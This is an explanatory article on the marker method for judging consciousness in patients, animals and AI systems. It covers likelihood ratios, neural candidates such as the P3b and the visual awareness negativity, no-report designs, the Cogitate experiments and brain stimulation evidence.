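# The Marker Method in Consciousness Science

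## What a marker of consciousness is

The marker method is a way of judging whether a person, an animal or a machine is conscious by looking for observable signs, called markers. A marker is a feature of behaviour, cognition, brain activity or computation whose presence raises the probability that a system is conscious. Doctors use markers when they ask an unresponsive patient to squeeze a hand, and most people use them when they take a yelping dog to be in pain. Since about 2000, as consciousness has returned to mainstream science, philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to make such judgements more systematic and to give explicit reasons for trusting one sign over another.

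Researchers need signs of consciousness because nobody can observe another being's experience. Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, says that consciousness is largely private and that outside observers have to work from indirect measures. This rarely matters with adults, who can say what they see and feel. For this reason the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, one of the sceptics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, regards verbal report as the gold standard and distrusts inferences from other behaviour. He warns that similar behaviour in two species can come from different mechanisms, and that unconscious circuits control more of human behaviour than people suppose, including much of what they call a fear response. A rat's freezing is then weaker evidence of felt fear than it looks, though LeDoux's worry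 is not that animals lack experience.

Nearly everyone agrees that healthy, awake adults are conscious. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) describes disputes about consciousness in fetuses and infants, in patients who stay unresponsive after severe brain injury, in people who are asleep, sedated or having a seizure, and in animals, AI systems, neural organoids (cultures of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) and xenobots (synthetic proto-organisms made from animal cells). The distribution question is which of all these are conscious.

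### The method and its target

Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) summarise the method in *Evaluating animal consciousness*, an essay in *Science*. If humans and another animal behave alike in some way, and the best explanation of the human behaviour involves conscious experience, then the animal's behaviour can count as evidence that it has conscious experience too. According to York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness*, a researcher picks one dimension of consciousness, such as feeling pain or seeing an object, finds the behavioural and anatomical features that go with it in humans, and looks for similar features in the target species, noting which are present and which are missing.

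The condition about the best explanation matters most. People pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel anything, so withdrawal from heat is poor evidence of pain in a crab. The condition also answers part of LeDoux's complaint, because a resemblance to human behaviour counts as evidence only if there is reason to think that experience is involved in that behaviour in humans.

Even a good marker does not prove consciousness. In The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots*, Tim Bayne, the philosopher who led the 2024 review, compares markers to a detective's clues. A clue need only be "credence-raising", meaning that it should make a careful person more confident. Several clues of different kinds might settle a case that no single clue could. The strength of a marker also depends on the system in which it is found. Andrews, Birch and Sebo give the example of language, which in humans is a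 marker of specific kinds of conscious thought and emotion. Large language models also produce fluent conversation, but they argue that language alone is not strong evidence in that case.

The marker method is meant to detect phenomenal consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished from access consciousness in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the subject, such as the warmth of a cup in the hand or the blue of the sea. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Most of what the method can measure relates to access consciousness, because access has effects that other people can observe.

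Access consciousness can be evidence of phenomenal consciousness even though we can imagine either without the other, as long as the two are in fact connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry compares them to fever and influenza, which we can also imagine separately, though fever is still evidence of influenza. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, accept this logic but name two obstacles to using it. Researchers disagree about which cognitive abilities require access consciousness, and about whether phenomenal consciousness "overflows" access, meaning that people experience more than they could ever report. If it does, a test that relies on access will miss some experiences.

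Being conscious at all is also different from having a particular experience. Negro and Mudrik compare being conscious to a car's engine being on. Global states such as wakefulness and dreaming are like the car's city and sport modes, and particular experiences come and go within them. A C-test (a procedure that checks for one or more markers to judge whether a system is conscious) is meant to determine only whether the engine is on. Many C-tests nevertheless look for a particular experience, such as hearing a tone or feeling pain. Finding one is enough, since a system that feels pain must be conscious, but not finding one doesn't show that the system is unconscious. A dreaming person, for example, is conscious but will fail any test that requires following instructions.

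Most C-tests assess whether a system is conscious now, not whether it has the capacity for consciousness. A person in dreamless sleep keeps that capacity but presumably has no experience. Fink's example of a question about capacity is whether fish can feel pain. If consciousness requires loops of activity between the thalamus and the cortex, fish cannot, because they have no cortex. If local feedback within sensory areas is enough, they might. Observing how a particular fish behaves would not decide between these two views.

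The marker method starts with consensus cases, whose conscious status nearly everyone accepts. The main ones are awake adults who can report their experiences. Negro and Mudrik add clearly non-conscious cases, such as shoes and socks, and the same adults after researchers have changed their condition, for example with an anaesthetic. Objects like socks are not much use for calibration, since almost any feature of interest would distinguish a person from a sock. A useful comparison is between conscious people and unconscious people who are otherwise as similar as possible.

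### Markers, definitions, theories and neural correlates

A definition of consciousness fixes what it means to ask whether something is conscious, while a marker helps to answer that question. The two are easy to confuse, and some scientists have proposed deliberately combining them. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, discuss a 2017 proposal by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider, who hold that the everyday word "consciousness" lumps together wakefulness, the global availability of information within an organism, and metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own processing). On this proposal, asking whether something is conscious means asking whether it has global availability or metacognition, both of which are relatively easy to study.

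There are good precedents for splitting a muddled concept, such as the chemist Joseph Black's distinction between heat and temperature. But Bayne and Shea object that the new concepts have to account for everything the old one covered, and nobody has shown that availability and metacognition do. Without such an argument, the proposal may simply change the subject. The objection seems right for the purposes of the marker method. Finding that information spreads widely through a newborn's brain may be a very good clue to whether the newborn feels anything, but it does not answer the question.

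A theory of consciousness goes further than a marker by proposing what makes some systems conscious and others not, and why. If we had the right theory, we would hardly need markers, but Bayne's essay mentions a review that listed 22 neurobiological theories, and they disagree about which systems can be conscious. Researchers can use a marker without settling that disagreement, just as physicians of different schools could use jaundice as a sign of hepatitis before anyone had found a hepatitis virus. Theories still suggest markers, and some researchers think markers must ultimately be justified by theories. That argument concerns validation, which means showing that a marker tracks consciousness in a given population.

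The neural correlate of consciousness is the minimal set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a conscious experience. Researchers looking for it already know when their volunteers are conscious of something, and they study what the brain is doing at those times. Negro and Mudrik point out that researchers using a C-test do the reverse, measuring the brain or behaviour to find out whether someone is conscious. A marker may be a by-product of the neural mechanisms of consciousness rather than one of them, and it need not be neural. Following a spoken command, for example, is a marker but not a brain mechanism. Conversely, a true neural correlate would be useless as a marker where no instrument could detect it.

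Hepatitis shows why a marker should be distinguished from what it marks. Bayne and Shea recount how physicians once diagnosed the disease from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. By studying which signs occurred together, investigators came to distinguish varieties of the disease and then found the viruses that cause them. Physicians can now use tests for the virus to correct diagnoses based on the old signs. They could not do this if they had defined hepatitis as jaundice and fever.

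### Necessary, sufficient, unique

People often confuse the claim that a feature is a marker of consciousness with three stronger claims. A feature is necessary for consciousness if nothing is conscious without it, sufficient if having it guarantees consciousness, and unique to consciousness if it never occurs in anything unconscious.

A feature can be necessary for consciousness without being a useful positive sign of it. Among hospital patients, blood flow to the brain is practically necessary for consciousness, but its presence is almost no evidence that a patient is conscious, because people under deep anaesthesia have it too. Its absence is strong evidence that a patient is not conscious.

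Sufficiency and uniqueness are harder to separate. As statements about which things have which features, they are equivalent, because if no unconscious system has the feature, then every system that has it is conscious. But people who call a feature sufficient often mean that it brings about consciousness, so that an engineer who built it into a machine would have built a conscious machine. A feature can be unique to conscious systems without causing consciousness. For example, a certain wave in a scalp recording might occur only in conscious people but contribute nothing to their experience. Claims of uniqueness also tend to be based on one population, and a feature that never occurs in unconscious adults might be common in unconscious machines.

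Some familiar signs of consciousness are not unique to it, even in humans. According to *From detection to decision* (2026), a paper on patients with disorders of consciousness, the brain can still process the meaning of words, respond to emotional content and tell stimuli apart when consciousness is absent. Brain activity that shows only such passive processing is therefore weak evidence of consciousness, while a reproducible, task-specific response to a command is much stronger evidence.

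A marker only has to be more common among conscious systems than among unconscious ones, and it can lack all three properties. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004), a statistical note for doctors, gives the example of heavy smoking as a sign of obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 42 had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for forty years or more; of 144 patients without it, only 2 had. Heavy smoking is excellent evidence of the disease, even though it is neither necessary for it, since 106 of the patients with the disease had not smoked that much, nor unique to it.

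The words "necessary" and "sufficient" are also used in a weaker sense, and switching between the two senses causes problems. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding describes markers as sufficient, or as both necessary and sufficient, for "our making an attribution" of consciousness. Used this way, the words state a rule about what researchers may conclude. A group of markers might justify a researcher in calling an octopus conscious even if no marker in the group makes the octopus conscious or guarantees that it is.

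### How much a marker tells

The strength of a marker as evidence depends on its sensitivity, the share of conscious cases in which it is present, and its specificity, the share of unconscious cases in which it is absent. A necessary marker has a sensitivity of 1, and a marker unique to consciousness has a specificity of 1. Real markers fall short on one or both measures, often by different amounts. Bayne and colleagues consider command following in unresponsive patients highly specific but presumably less sensitive, because a conscious patient may not hear or understand the command.

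The likelihood ratio combines the two numbers. It is how many times more probable an observation is if the system is conscious than if it is not. Finding the marker present and finding it absent are different observations, so each has its own ratio:

likelihood ratio if present = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio if absent = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of consciousness, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it where it was. To apply the ratio, one first turns the starting probability, or prior, into odds, which means dividing the probability by one minus itself. Then:

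posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the resulting odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability. Deeks and Altman describe likelihood ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances. Heavy smoking, when present, has a ratio of about 20, which raises a prior of 0.1 to about 0.7. When absent, it has a ratio of 0.73, which barely changes the probability.

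As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a researcher gives an animal a 0.30 prior probability of being conscious, and that the marker has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. The prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. If the animal shows the marker, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, the odds become about 2.57, and the probability rises to 0.72. If it does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, the odds become about 0.19, and the probability falls to 0.16.

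The same result is easier to see with whole numbers. Imagine 100 such cases, 30 of them conscious.

| | Conscious | Not conscious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Marker absent | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The columns give the sensitivity, 18 of the 30 conscious cases (0.6), and the specificity, 63 of the 70 non-conscious cases (0.9). The rows give the probability that a case is conscious when the marker is present or absent, which is what the researcher wants to know. Of the 25 cases with the marker, 18 are conscious (0.72), and of the 75 without it, 12 are (0.16). The most common mistake with such figures is to read the specificity of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that an animal with the marker is conscious.

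The resulting probability depends heavily on the prior. Given the same marker, a researcher who began at 0.05 ends at 0.24, and one who began at 0.60 ends at 0.90. In *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye doctors, Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) advise repeating the calculation with several sensible priors to see whether the conclusion holds. For consciousness it often will not, because sensible people start with very different priors. They can still agree on how much the marker should shift their odds.

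Negro and Mudrik stress that a probability of 0.72 measures the researcher's uncertainty about whether the animal is conscious. It does not mean that the animal is 72 per cent conscious. The calculation has no bearing on whether consciousness comes in degrees.

The ratio also depends on the population being tested, not only on the marker. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing AI systems, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) add that the ratio should be 1 when a test cannot be run. For example, one C-test records how patients sniff at pleasant and unpleasant smells. A computer cannot sniff, so its lack of response is not evidence for or against consciousness.

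Parikh and colleagues label the columns in their version of the table "gold standard", meaning an independent way of telling who has the disease. There is no gold standard for consciousness in bees or newborns, so nobody can count how many cases belong in each column, and any sensitivity or specificity quoted for them is an estimate carried over from other groups. Awake adults who can report their experiences are the closest thing to confirmed cases for the conscious column. The unconscious column is less certain even in adults, because researchers dispute how much experience survives in sleep and under sedation.

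## How candidate neural markers are found and tested in people who can report

Researchers who study the perception of particular stimuli can fill the unconscious column of a likelihood table without testing sleeping or sedated people. They compare the stimuli an awake person perceives with those the same person misses. Someone who sees a face on one trial and misses it on the next provides a case for each column within seconds.

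### The contrastive method

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced the contrastive method in 1986, and *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (Paßler, 2023) describes it as still the standard way of looking for neural correlates. Researchers present a stimulus near the threshold of perception, so that people perceive it on about half the trials. After each trial, the participant reports whether they perceived it. The researchers record brain activity throughout, sort the trials by report, and subtract the average recording for "unseen" trials from the average for "seen" trials. Since the stimulus hardly differed between the two groups, the remaining difference should have to do with perceiving it.

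Much of this work uses electroencephalography (EEG), which tracks voltage at the scalp to within a few milliseconds. Averaging over many trials reveals a sequence of peaks and troughs after the stimulus. Each is named with P or N, for positive or negative, and a number for its order or approximate timing, so an N170 is a trough about 170 milliseconds after the stimulus. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity better but is too slow to show the order of events.

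Masking is one of several ways to keep a stimulus at the edge of perception. A second image follows the target so closely that it interferes with the target's processing, and the experimenter controls visibility by changing the delay. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, showed faces for 8 milliseconds and followed them with scrambled faces. Participants reported seeing 1 per cent of the faces when the mask came 17 milliseconds after the face appeared, 4 per cent at 33, 58 per cent at 50, 89 per cent at 67 and 95 per cent at 83, with the sharpest rise between 33 and 50 milliseconds.

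When masking studies compare trials with different delays, the seen and unseen trials differ in what was on the screen as well as in what the person saw. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, note that the field has moved towards designs that avoid this problem. In a near-threshold design, the experimenter fixes the faintness of a picture or tone at the level where a given person detects it half the time, so the stimulus is the same whether or not they detect it. In an attentional blink design, people watch a rapid stream of images containing two targets. They often miss the second target if it comes soon after the first, although they would easily see it on its own.

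In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and perception alternates between the two while nothing on the screen changes. Paßler recounts a classic experiment with monkeys in which only about 20 per cent of cells in the primary visual cortex followed the image the animal perceived, compared with up to 90 per cent in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing.

The method has produced too many candidates. Paßler draws on a database of 412 experiments and finds that, for visual experiences alone, 137 favour the back of the cortex, 85 favour parietal areas and 71 favour frontal ones. The proposed timings range from about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus to 300 or later. Researchers have discarded some ideas, but most of the other candidates are still under consideration. According to *Consciousness science* (2025), a review of the field, few now think that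 rhythmic activity at around 40 cycles per second is uniquely tied to consciousness, though this was once a popular hypothesis.

### Why a difference between trials is not yet a marker

The surplus of candidate markers arises mainly because seen and unseen trials differ in more than experience. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012) argue in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* that subtracting brain activity in unseen trials from activity in seen trials mixes the neural basis of an experience with its prerequisites, which make the experience more likely, and its consequences.

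Prerequisites for an experience can begin before the stimulus. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex sometimes makes a person see a flash of light, called a phosphene. Aru and colleagues cite an experiment in which the likelihood of a phosphene differed by 15 per cent depending on the phase of the brain's ten-cycle-per-second alpha rhythm when the pulse arrived. That phase comes before the experience, so it cannot be part of it. As a marker, it would be like blood flow in hospital patients, because it helps experience to occur but is often present without it.

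To separate neural correlates of consciousness from its prerequisites and consequences, Aru and colleagues propose bringing the same stimulus into consciousness by different routes and keeping only the neural differences the routes share. In a 2011 experiment by Lucia Melloni and colleagues, people rated the visibility of an image hidden in noise. They could sometimes see it because the image was strong enough and sometimes because they knew what to expect. A difference in brain activity at about 100 milliseconds separated seen from unseen trials only when people had no expectations, so it probably reflected a prerequisite. A late positive wave appeared only when people had to put the image into working memory, so it probably reflected a consequence. The difference that appeared regardless of expectations or working memory demands came at about 200 milliseconds.

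Attention makes people more likely to notice a faint stimulus and also strengthens the brain's response to it. Expectation also helps people notice a stimulus, but tends to weaken the response. If a signal rises with attention and falls with expectation while the person sees equally well in both cases, it is unlikely to be the neural basis of seeing. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can be conscious of something without attending to it at all.

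Consequences of experience are harder to deal with, because some of them track experience very closely. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, fire when a patient reports recognising a picture and stay silent when the patient does not. But people who have lost this region still have moment-to-moment experiences, though they fail to form memories of them, so Aru and colleagues conclude that the firing is a consequence of experience. The firing is therefore not a neural correlate of experience, but it can still be a marker. In most adults it would be excellent evidence that a person had perceived the picture, while its absence in a patient without the region would not be evidence that the patient had failed to perceive it.

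Seeing a stimulus also makes people better at tasks involving it, so the subtraction may pick up accuracy instead of experience. Researchers can control for this by matching performance. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham compared conditions in which people did equally well on a visual task but differed in how often they said they had seen the target. The usual subtraction shows a wide network of frontal and parietal areas, but with performance matched, activity differed between the conditions in only part of the prefrontal cortex. The gap between accuracy and experience is wider in blindsight, where people respond correctly to things they deny seeing.

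Reports also depend on each person's threshold for saying "seen". Paßler recalls a 1947 finding by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman that people take longer to report an indecent word than a neutral one, presumably because they want to be sure. A cautious participant reports faintly perceived trials as "unseen", so the researcher ends up comparing clear experiences with dim ones. Cohen and colleagues guarded against the opposite error by including trials with no face and excluding anyone who claimed to see faces on more than 20 per cent of them. Other researchers let people rate visibility on a scale. Forcing people to choose between alternatives removes the threshold, but a correct choice only shows sensitivity to the stimulus, which even a thermostat has. No measure satisfies everyone, and reports are least reliable near the threshold, where the contrastive method relies on them.

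The last confound is the act of reporting. A person asked whether a face appeared must remember it, classify it, judge how sure they are and prepare a response, and they can do most of this only if they noticed the face. No-report designs try to remove these steps while leaving the experience in place. Stockart and colleagues describe three versions. In inattentional blindness experiments, people first do a task while an unannounced pattern appears, and many fail to notice it. The researchers then tell them about the pattern and repeat the task. People now see the pattern, but it is still irrelevant to their task until a final phase, when it becomes the target. In the second version, researchers infer perception from involuntary eye movements, which follow the image that dominates during rivalry. In the third, they vary the strength of the stimulus and assume that people perceive strong stimuli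 whether or not anyone asks about them.

These designs have their own weakness, which the philosopher Ned Block calls the bored monkey problem. Even without a button to press, a person may still name the face, wonder about it or commit it to memory. Block would prefer designs in which people do not notice the change in what they perceive, such as rivalry between moving dots of the same colour. But if nobody notices the change, sceptics can deny that experience changed.

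### Excluding candidates instead of finding them

Because of these problems, Paßler gives up, for now, on identifying the true correlate. In his exclusionary approach, the researcher keeps experience stable and varies something else, such as the task, the report or attention, whereas the usual experiment varies experience and tries to hold everything else fixed. Brain activity that changes while experience stays the same cannot be what makes the difference between having the experience and not having it.

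This puts much less weight on reports. Even sceptics about introspection accept that people can tell whether one vivid experience is clearer than another, though people may be poor judges of whether they glimpsed a faint shape. Paßler therefore allows reports only for comparing vivid experiences, and only where a perceptual judgement can back them up. The drawback is that the method does not identify which of the surviving candidates is right.

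Researchers also need to be careful about which brain activity they exclude as a candidate marker. In a 2014 study by Stefan Frässle and colleagues, each eye saw a grating moving in a different direction, and eye movements revealed which one the person perceived. Much of the frontal activity linked to rivalry disappeared when people watched without reporting the switches. According to the study's title, frontal activity does not relate to perception. Paßler accepts this only for the activity that disappeared, since other activity in the same areas may still matter.

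This kind of exclusion rules out a signal as a candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness, but rules it out as a candidate marker only if the signal also turns out to be common in unconscious processing, or so often missing in conscious cases that looking for it is pointless. The P3b is a good test of this distinction.

### The P3b

The P3b is a positive wave that begins about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and is largest over the parietal scalp. Many experiments found it when people perceived a stimulus but not when they missed it. In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene varied the delay between a target and its mask. Early activity grew steadily with the delay, while late activity jumped at the delay at which people began to report seeing the target.

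The jump fitted the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a stimulus becomes conscious when many distant brain areas share information about it. Below a threshold, activity stays local and dies away, but above it, areas across the brain start to sustain one another's activity. Supporters of the theory call this ignition, and they took the P3b to be its trace at the scalp. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) still presents late, non-linear ignition as a signature of conscious access.

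Researchers usually produce the P3b by playing a repeated tone with an occasional different one. Only the unusual tone evokes the wave, although people hear the ordinary tones too. In *Perceptual awareness negativity* (2021), Dembski, Koch and Pitts took this as a hint that the wave depends on a stimulus mattering to the listener's task, and collected more than twelve studies in which people perceived a stimulus and no P3b followed. In one, the wave accompanied awareness of masked digits when people judged their size but not when they judged their colour. In another, people had to match a touch to a visual signal, so feeling nothing was as informative as feeling something. The P3b then no longer distinguished touches that people felt from touches they missed.

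Cohen and colleagues ran perhaps the cleanest version, with 25 participants. In half the experiment, people reported after every trial whether they had seen a face. In the other half, they pressed a button only when a green ring appeared where the faces were shown, so they were looking at the right place at the right time but had no reason to care about the faces. Before collecting the data, the researchers specified that a signal of seeing should hardly change between the two shortest delays, rise across the two middle steps, where reports of seeing rose, and level off at the end.

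| Signal | 17 to 33 ms | 33 to 50 ms | 50 to 67 ms | 67 to 83 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces reported as seen | 1% to 4% | 4% to 58% | 58% to 89% | 89% to 95% |
| P3b, with report | no change | rises | rises | rises |
| P3b, without report | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| P1 (100–140 ms), without report | rises | rises | no change | no change |
| N170 or awareness negativity, without report | rises | rises | no change | no change |
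| N2 (250–290 ms), without report | no change | rises | rises | no change |

*"No change" means no statistically significant change in the results of Cohen and colleagues.*

When people reported what they saw, the P3b came close to the expected pattern, although it kept growing at the longest delays. When they made no report, there was no measurable P3b at any delay, even where they would almost certainly have seen the face. A longer-lasting pattern of brain activity, which supporters of late ignition also regard as a signature of conscious perception, appeared only when people reported.

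### Replies on behalf of the P3b

One reply is that people in the no-report conditions did not see the stimuli. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception*, which found a strong P3b for perceived motion, raises this objection to the early inattentional blindness experiments. Participants in those experiments filled in a questionnaire after a block of 600 trials, so they had to remember something irrelevant that had happened, on average, more than five minutes before. The objection is fair to those experiments but has less force against Cohen and colleagues, whose participants were watching the exact place where the faces appeared. Cohen and colleagues do concede that they assumed, but could not show, that people saw the faces equally often in both halves.

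A subtler version is that people saw the stimuli, but less vividly, because they were paying less attention. *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* (Chen, Cheng and Hsieh, 2022) tested this in two experiments. In the first, stimuli did look weaker to people who did not have to report them. In the second, this loss of vividness made no difference to the size of the P3b, so it does not explain the missing P3b.

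Supporters of the workspace theory can also argue that the instruments may have failed to detect a signal that was there. Stockart and colleagues stress that scalp recordings blur together activity from different sources and can miss small or brief effects. Electrodes inside the brains of animals have picked up prefrontal activity in no-report experiments where fMRI and scalp recordings had not. Kronemer, Prince and colleagues (2022) used eye measurements to work out which stimuli people had perceived, and found that the brain networks active independently of report included frontal and parietal areas. This is a good defence of the prefrontal cortex's role, but it does little for the P3b, because scalp recordings pick up that wave easily when people have a task.

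The most promising reply gives up the P3b and keeps ignition. According to *Consciousness science*, researchers have linked ignition with a divergence in brain activity 250 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, earlier than the main part of the P3b. In her 2025 talk *Bifurcation dynamics*, the neuroscientist Claire Sergent asks whether conscious and unconscious processing differ only in degree or whether brain activity splits into two regimes. Cohen and colleagues found an N2 wave that splits in this way without any report and peaks at about the right time for ignition. However, they think it comes too early for the workspace theory and too late for theories that place consciousness in the first stages of sensory processing. It is also a single result, and the wave did not show the pattern when people had to report. The researchers suspect that the P3b obscured it and found some support for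 this in participants with a small P3b, but they looked for that only after seeing the data.

Dembski and colleagues reject the P3b as a neural correlate of consciousness because a conscious experience can occur without it, so it can't be part of what makes the experience conscious. A marker doesn't have to be present in every conscious experience. Awake adults perceive many things without producing a P3b, which shows that it has low sensitivity as a marker, but not that it often occurs without consciousness. Dembski and colleagues mention a few experiments that hint that it does, but regard them as disputed, and allow that the P3b may be sufficient for consciousness of a stimulus without being necessary. In that case, a clear P3b would be strong evidence of consciousness, and a missing one would be only weak evidence against it. One study they cite found no P3b in 10 of 11 patients diagnosed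 as minimally conscious.

Several other waves fail in the opposite direction, because finding them is little evidence that the stimulus was conscious. The N170, a response to faces, occurs even when people cannot see the face. The N400, a response to words that do not fit their context, occurs even when masking has made the word invisible. The mismatch negativity, a response to a break in a pattern of sounds, persists in every stage of sleep.

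### The visual awareness negativity

Dembski and colleagues propose a different candidate, the perceptual awareness negativity. Between about 100 and 300 milliseconds after a visual stimulus, the voltage over the back of the head is more negative when people see the stimulus than when they do not, a difference called the visual awareness negativity. A similar difference occurs for sounds and, on more limited evidence, for touch, and it does not depend on people having a task. They argue that all three are forms of one general negativity, which arises in the sensory areas of the cortex 120 to 200 milliseconds after the stimulus.

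Six studies had failed to find the visual awareness negativity where it was expected. Five of them presented stimuli on one side of the visual field but averaged the recordings from both hemispheres, which could have hidden the negativity because it is largest on the side opposite the stimulus. Two later studies repeated such experiments, analysed the hemispheres separately and found it. The sixth study had shown only faces, which makes the awareness negativity almost impossible to distinguish from the N170.

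That last difficulty arose again in 2024, in the masked-face experiment. Its researchers included Cole Dembski and Michael Pitts, who had made the case for the awareness negativity. The signal failed their test. It grew between 17 and 33 milliseconds, when people saw almost none of the faces, and stayed flat between 50 and 67, when reports of seeing rose by about thirty points (see the table). Its pattern was closer to that of the P1, an early wave that depends on the strength of the stimulus. The researchers do not treat this as a refutation, because they added the analysis afterwards and the N170, which can follow unseen faces, may have contaminated the result. But the claim that nobody had dissociated the negativity from consciousness is weaker than it was in 2021.

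The awareness negativity has a practical drawback as a marker. Researchers obtain it by subtracting the brain's response on unseen trials from its response on seen ones, so they need reports, or a reliable substitute, to sort the trials. They cannot sort trials this way with a newborn or an unresponsive patient, and the raw negative voltage is mostly the brain's ordinary response to light or sound. With a P3b, they can at least look for a large positive wave after a stimulus.

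### The Cogitate experiments

Most studies in this literature come from laboratories that favour one theory. According to *Consciousness science*, only about 15 per cent of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory, and only 7 per cent tested more than one. The Cogitate Consortium tried to change this with an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on the experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Its main paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

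The second theory, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the cortex. The consortium had researchers committed to neither theory run the experiments. They tested 256 people, some with fMRI, others with magnetoencephalography (which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity), and others with electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy.

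The design used only clearly visible pictures instead of the usual contrast between seen and unseen ones. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few rare targets and did not have to respond to most pictures. Integrated information theory predicts that activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture does, and that areas there stay in synchrony throughout. The workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees and ignites briefly when the picture appears and again when it vanishes.

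The results partly supported each theory. Activity in occipital and lateral temporal areas lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex that it also predicted. The inferior frontal cortex carried information about the picture's category, and frontal and early visual areas synchronised in a way that depended on its content, as the workspace theory predicted. But the researchers generally found no ignition when the picture vanished, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about features such as the direction a face was pointing, though viewers plainly saw them.

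Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of the workspace theory can argue that people who have already identified a picture may not notice when it disappears, in which case there would be no new conscious event to cause an ignition. In 2023, after the consortium had presented its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central claims.

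For the marker method, the design of these experiments matters more than the score. Everyone saw every picture, so the experiments avoid the unreliable reports that trouble near-threshold studies, but they also have no unconscious condition. Activity that lasts as long as a picture might follow either the experience or the light reaching the eye, and only a comparison with unseen pictures can show which. The absence of a second ignition is more useful, because if ignition happens mainly when something new gets attention, a person looking steadily at an unchanging scene may show no ignition while being fully conscious.

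### What stimulation and lesions add

All these experiments record brain activity that accompanies experience. To show that some activity is sufficient for an experience, researchers would produce the activity and see whether the experience follows, as *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains. To show that it is necessary, they would remove the activity and see whether the experience stops. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a review of that method, argues that the emphasis on correlates has led researchers to undervalue evidence from stimulation.

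A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex can produce a phosphene, a flash seen with no light reaching the eye, so retinal activity is not part of the minimal basis of seeing a flash. But activity in the visual cortex may not be enough by itself, because the stimulated neurons excite others elsewhere. A strict test of minimal sufficiency would activate one set of cells without changing activity in any others, and no existing technique can do that.

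Stimulating the frontal lobes has had less dramatic effects. Omri Raccah, Ned Block and Kieran Fox (2021), in *Does the prefrontal cortex play an essential role in consciousness?*, reviewed cases in which doctors had stimulated patients' brains through electrodes. Stimulating the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, towards the underside and midline of the frontal lobes, reliably changed what patients experienced. Stimulating the front and outer parts, which matter most to the workspace theory, seldom produced anything patients could report. Supporters of the theory can reply that a crude current is unlikely to reproduce the organised activity of a workspace.

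Damage to the prefrontal cortex affects conscious perception, but less than one might expect. Aru and colleagues discuss a masking experiment in which patients with such damage needed a longer delay to see the target but still did the task fairly well. The prefrontal cortex may therefore support or maintain a percept without being part of its basis. In healthy people, magnetic stimulation of the same region disturbed their judgements of how well they had seen something, but not their ability to tell stimuli apart. In another experiment, frontal stimulation changed people's deliberate control over which version of an ambiguous image they saw, but not the spontaneous switches between versions.

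Results like the last one are the most persuasive because the stimulation had a demonstrable effect. A pulse that affects neither experience nor anything else may have failed to disturb the region. Temporary stimulation also has an advantage over lesions, since the brain has no time to reorganise. After permanent damage other areas may take over, so even if a patient still sees without some region, that region may have played a part in seeing before the injury.

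Even an ideal stimulation experiment would establish only part of what a marker needs. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, points out that the usual definition of a neural correlate requires minimal sufficiency, while working scientists look for activity that is unique to an experience. Measuring specificity means looking for the activity in people who are not having the experience. Sufficiency, as defined, also depends on the rest of the brain being in a suitable condition. A pulse to the visual cortex of a deeply anaesthetised patient still makes neurons fire, but the patient presumably sees no flash.

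## The perturbational complexity index, a neural marker of being conscious at all

When a magnetic pulse from a coil stimulates an awake person's cortex, the activity spreads to other areas over the next third of a second, and each area responds in its own way. In deep sleep or under most anaesthetics, the activity either dies out near the coil or spreads as one large, uniform wave. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) quantifies this difference. Unlike the P3b, it is meant to show whether a person is conscious at all, regardless of what they are perceiving, and the person does not have to do anything.

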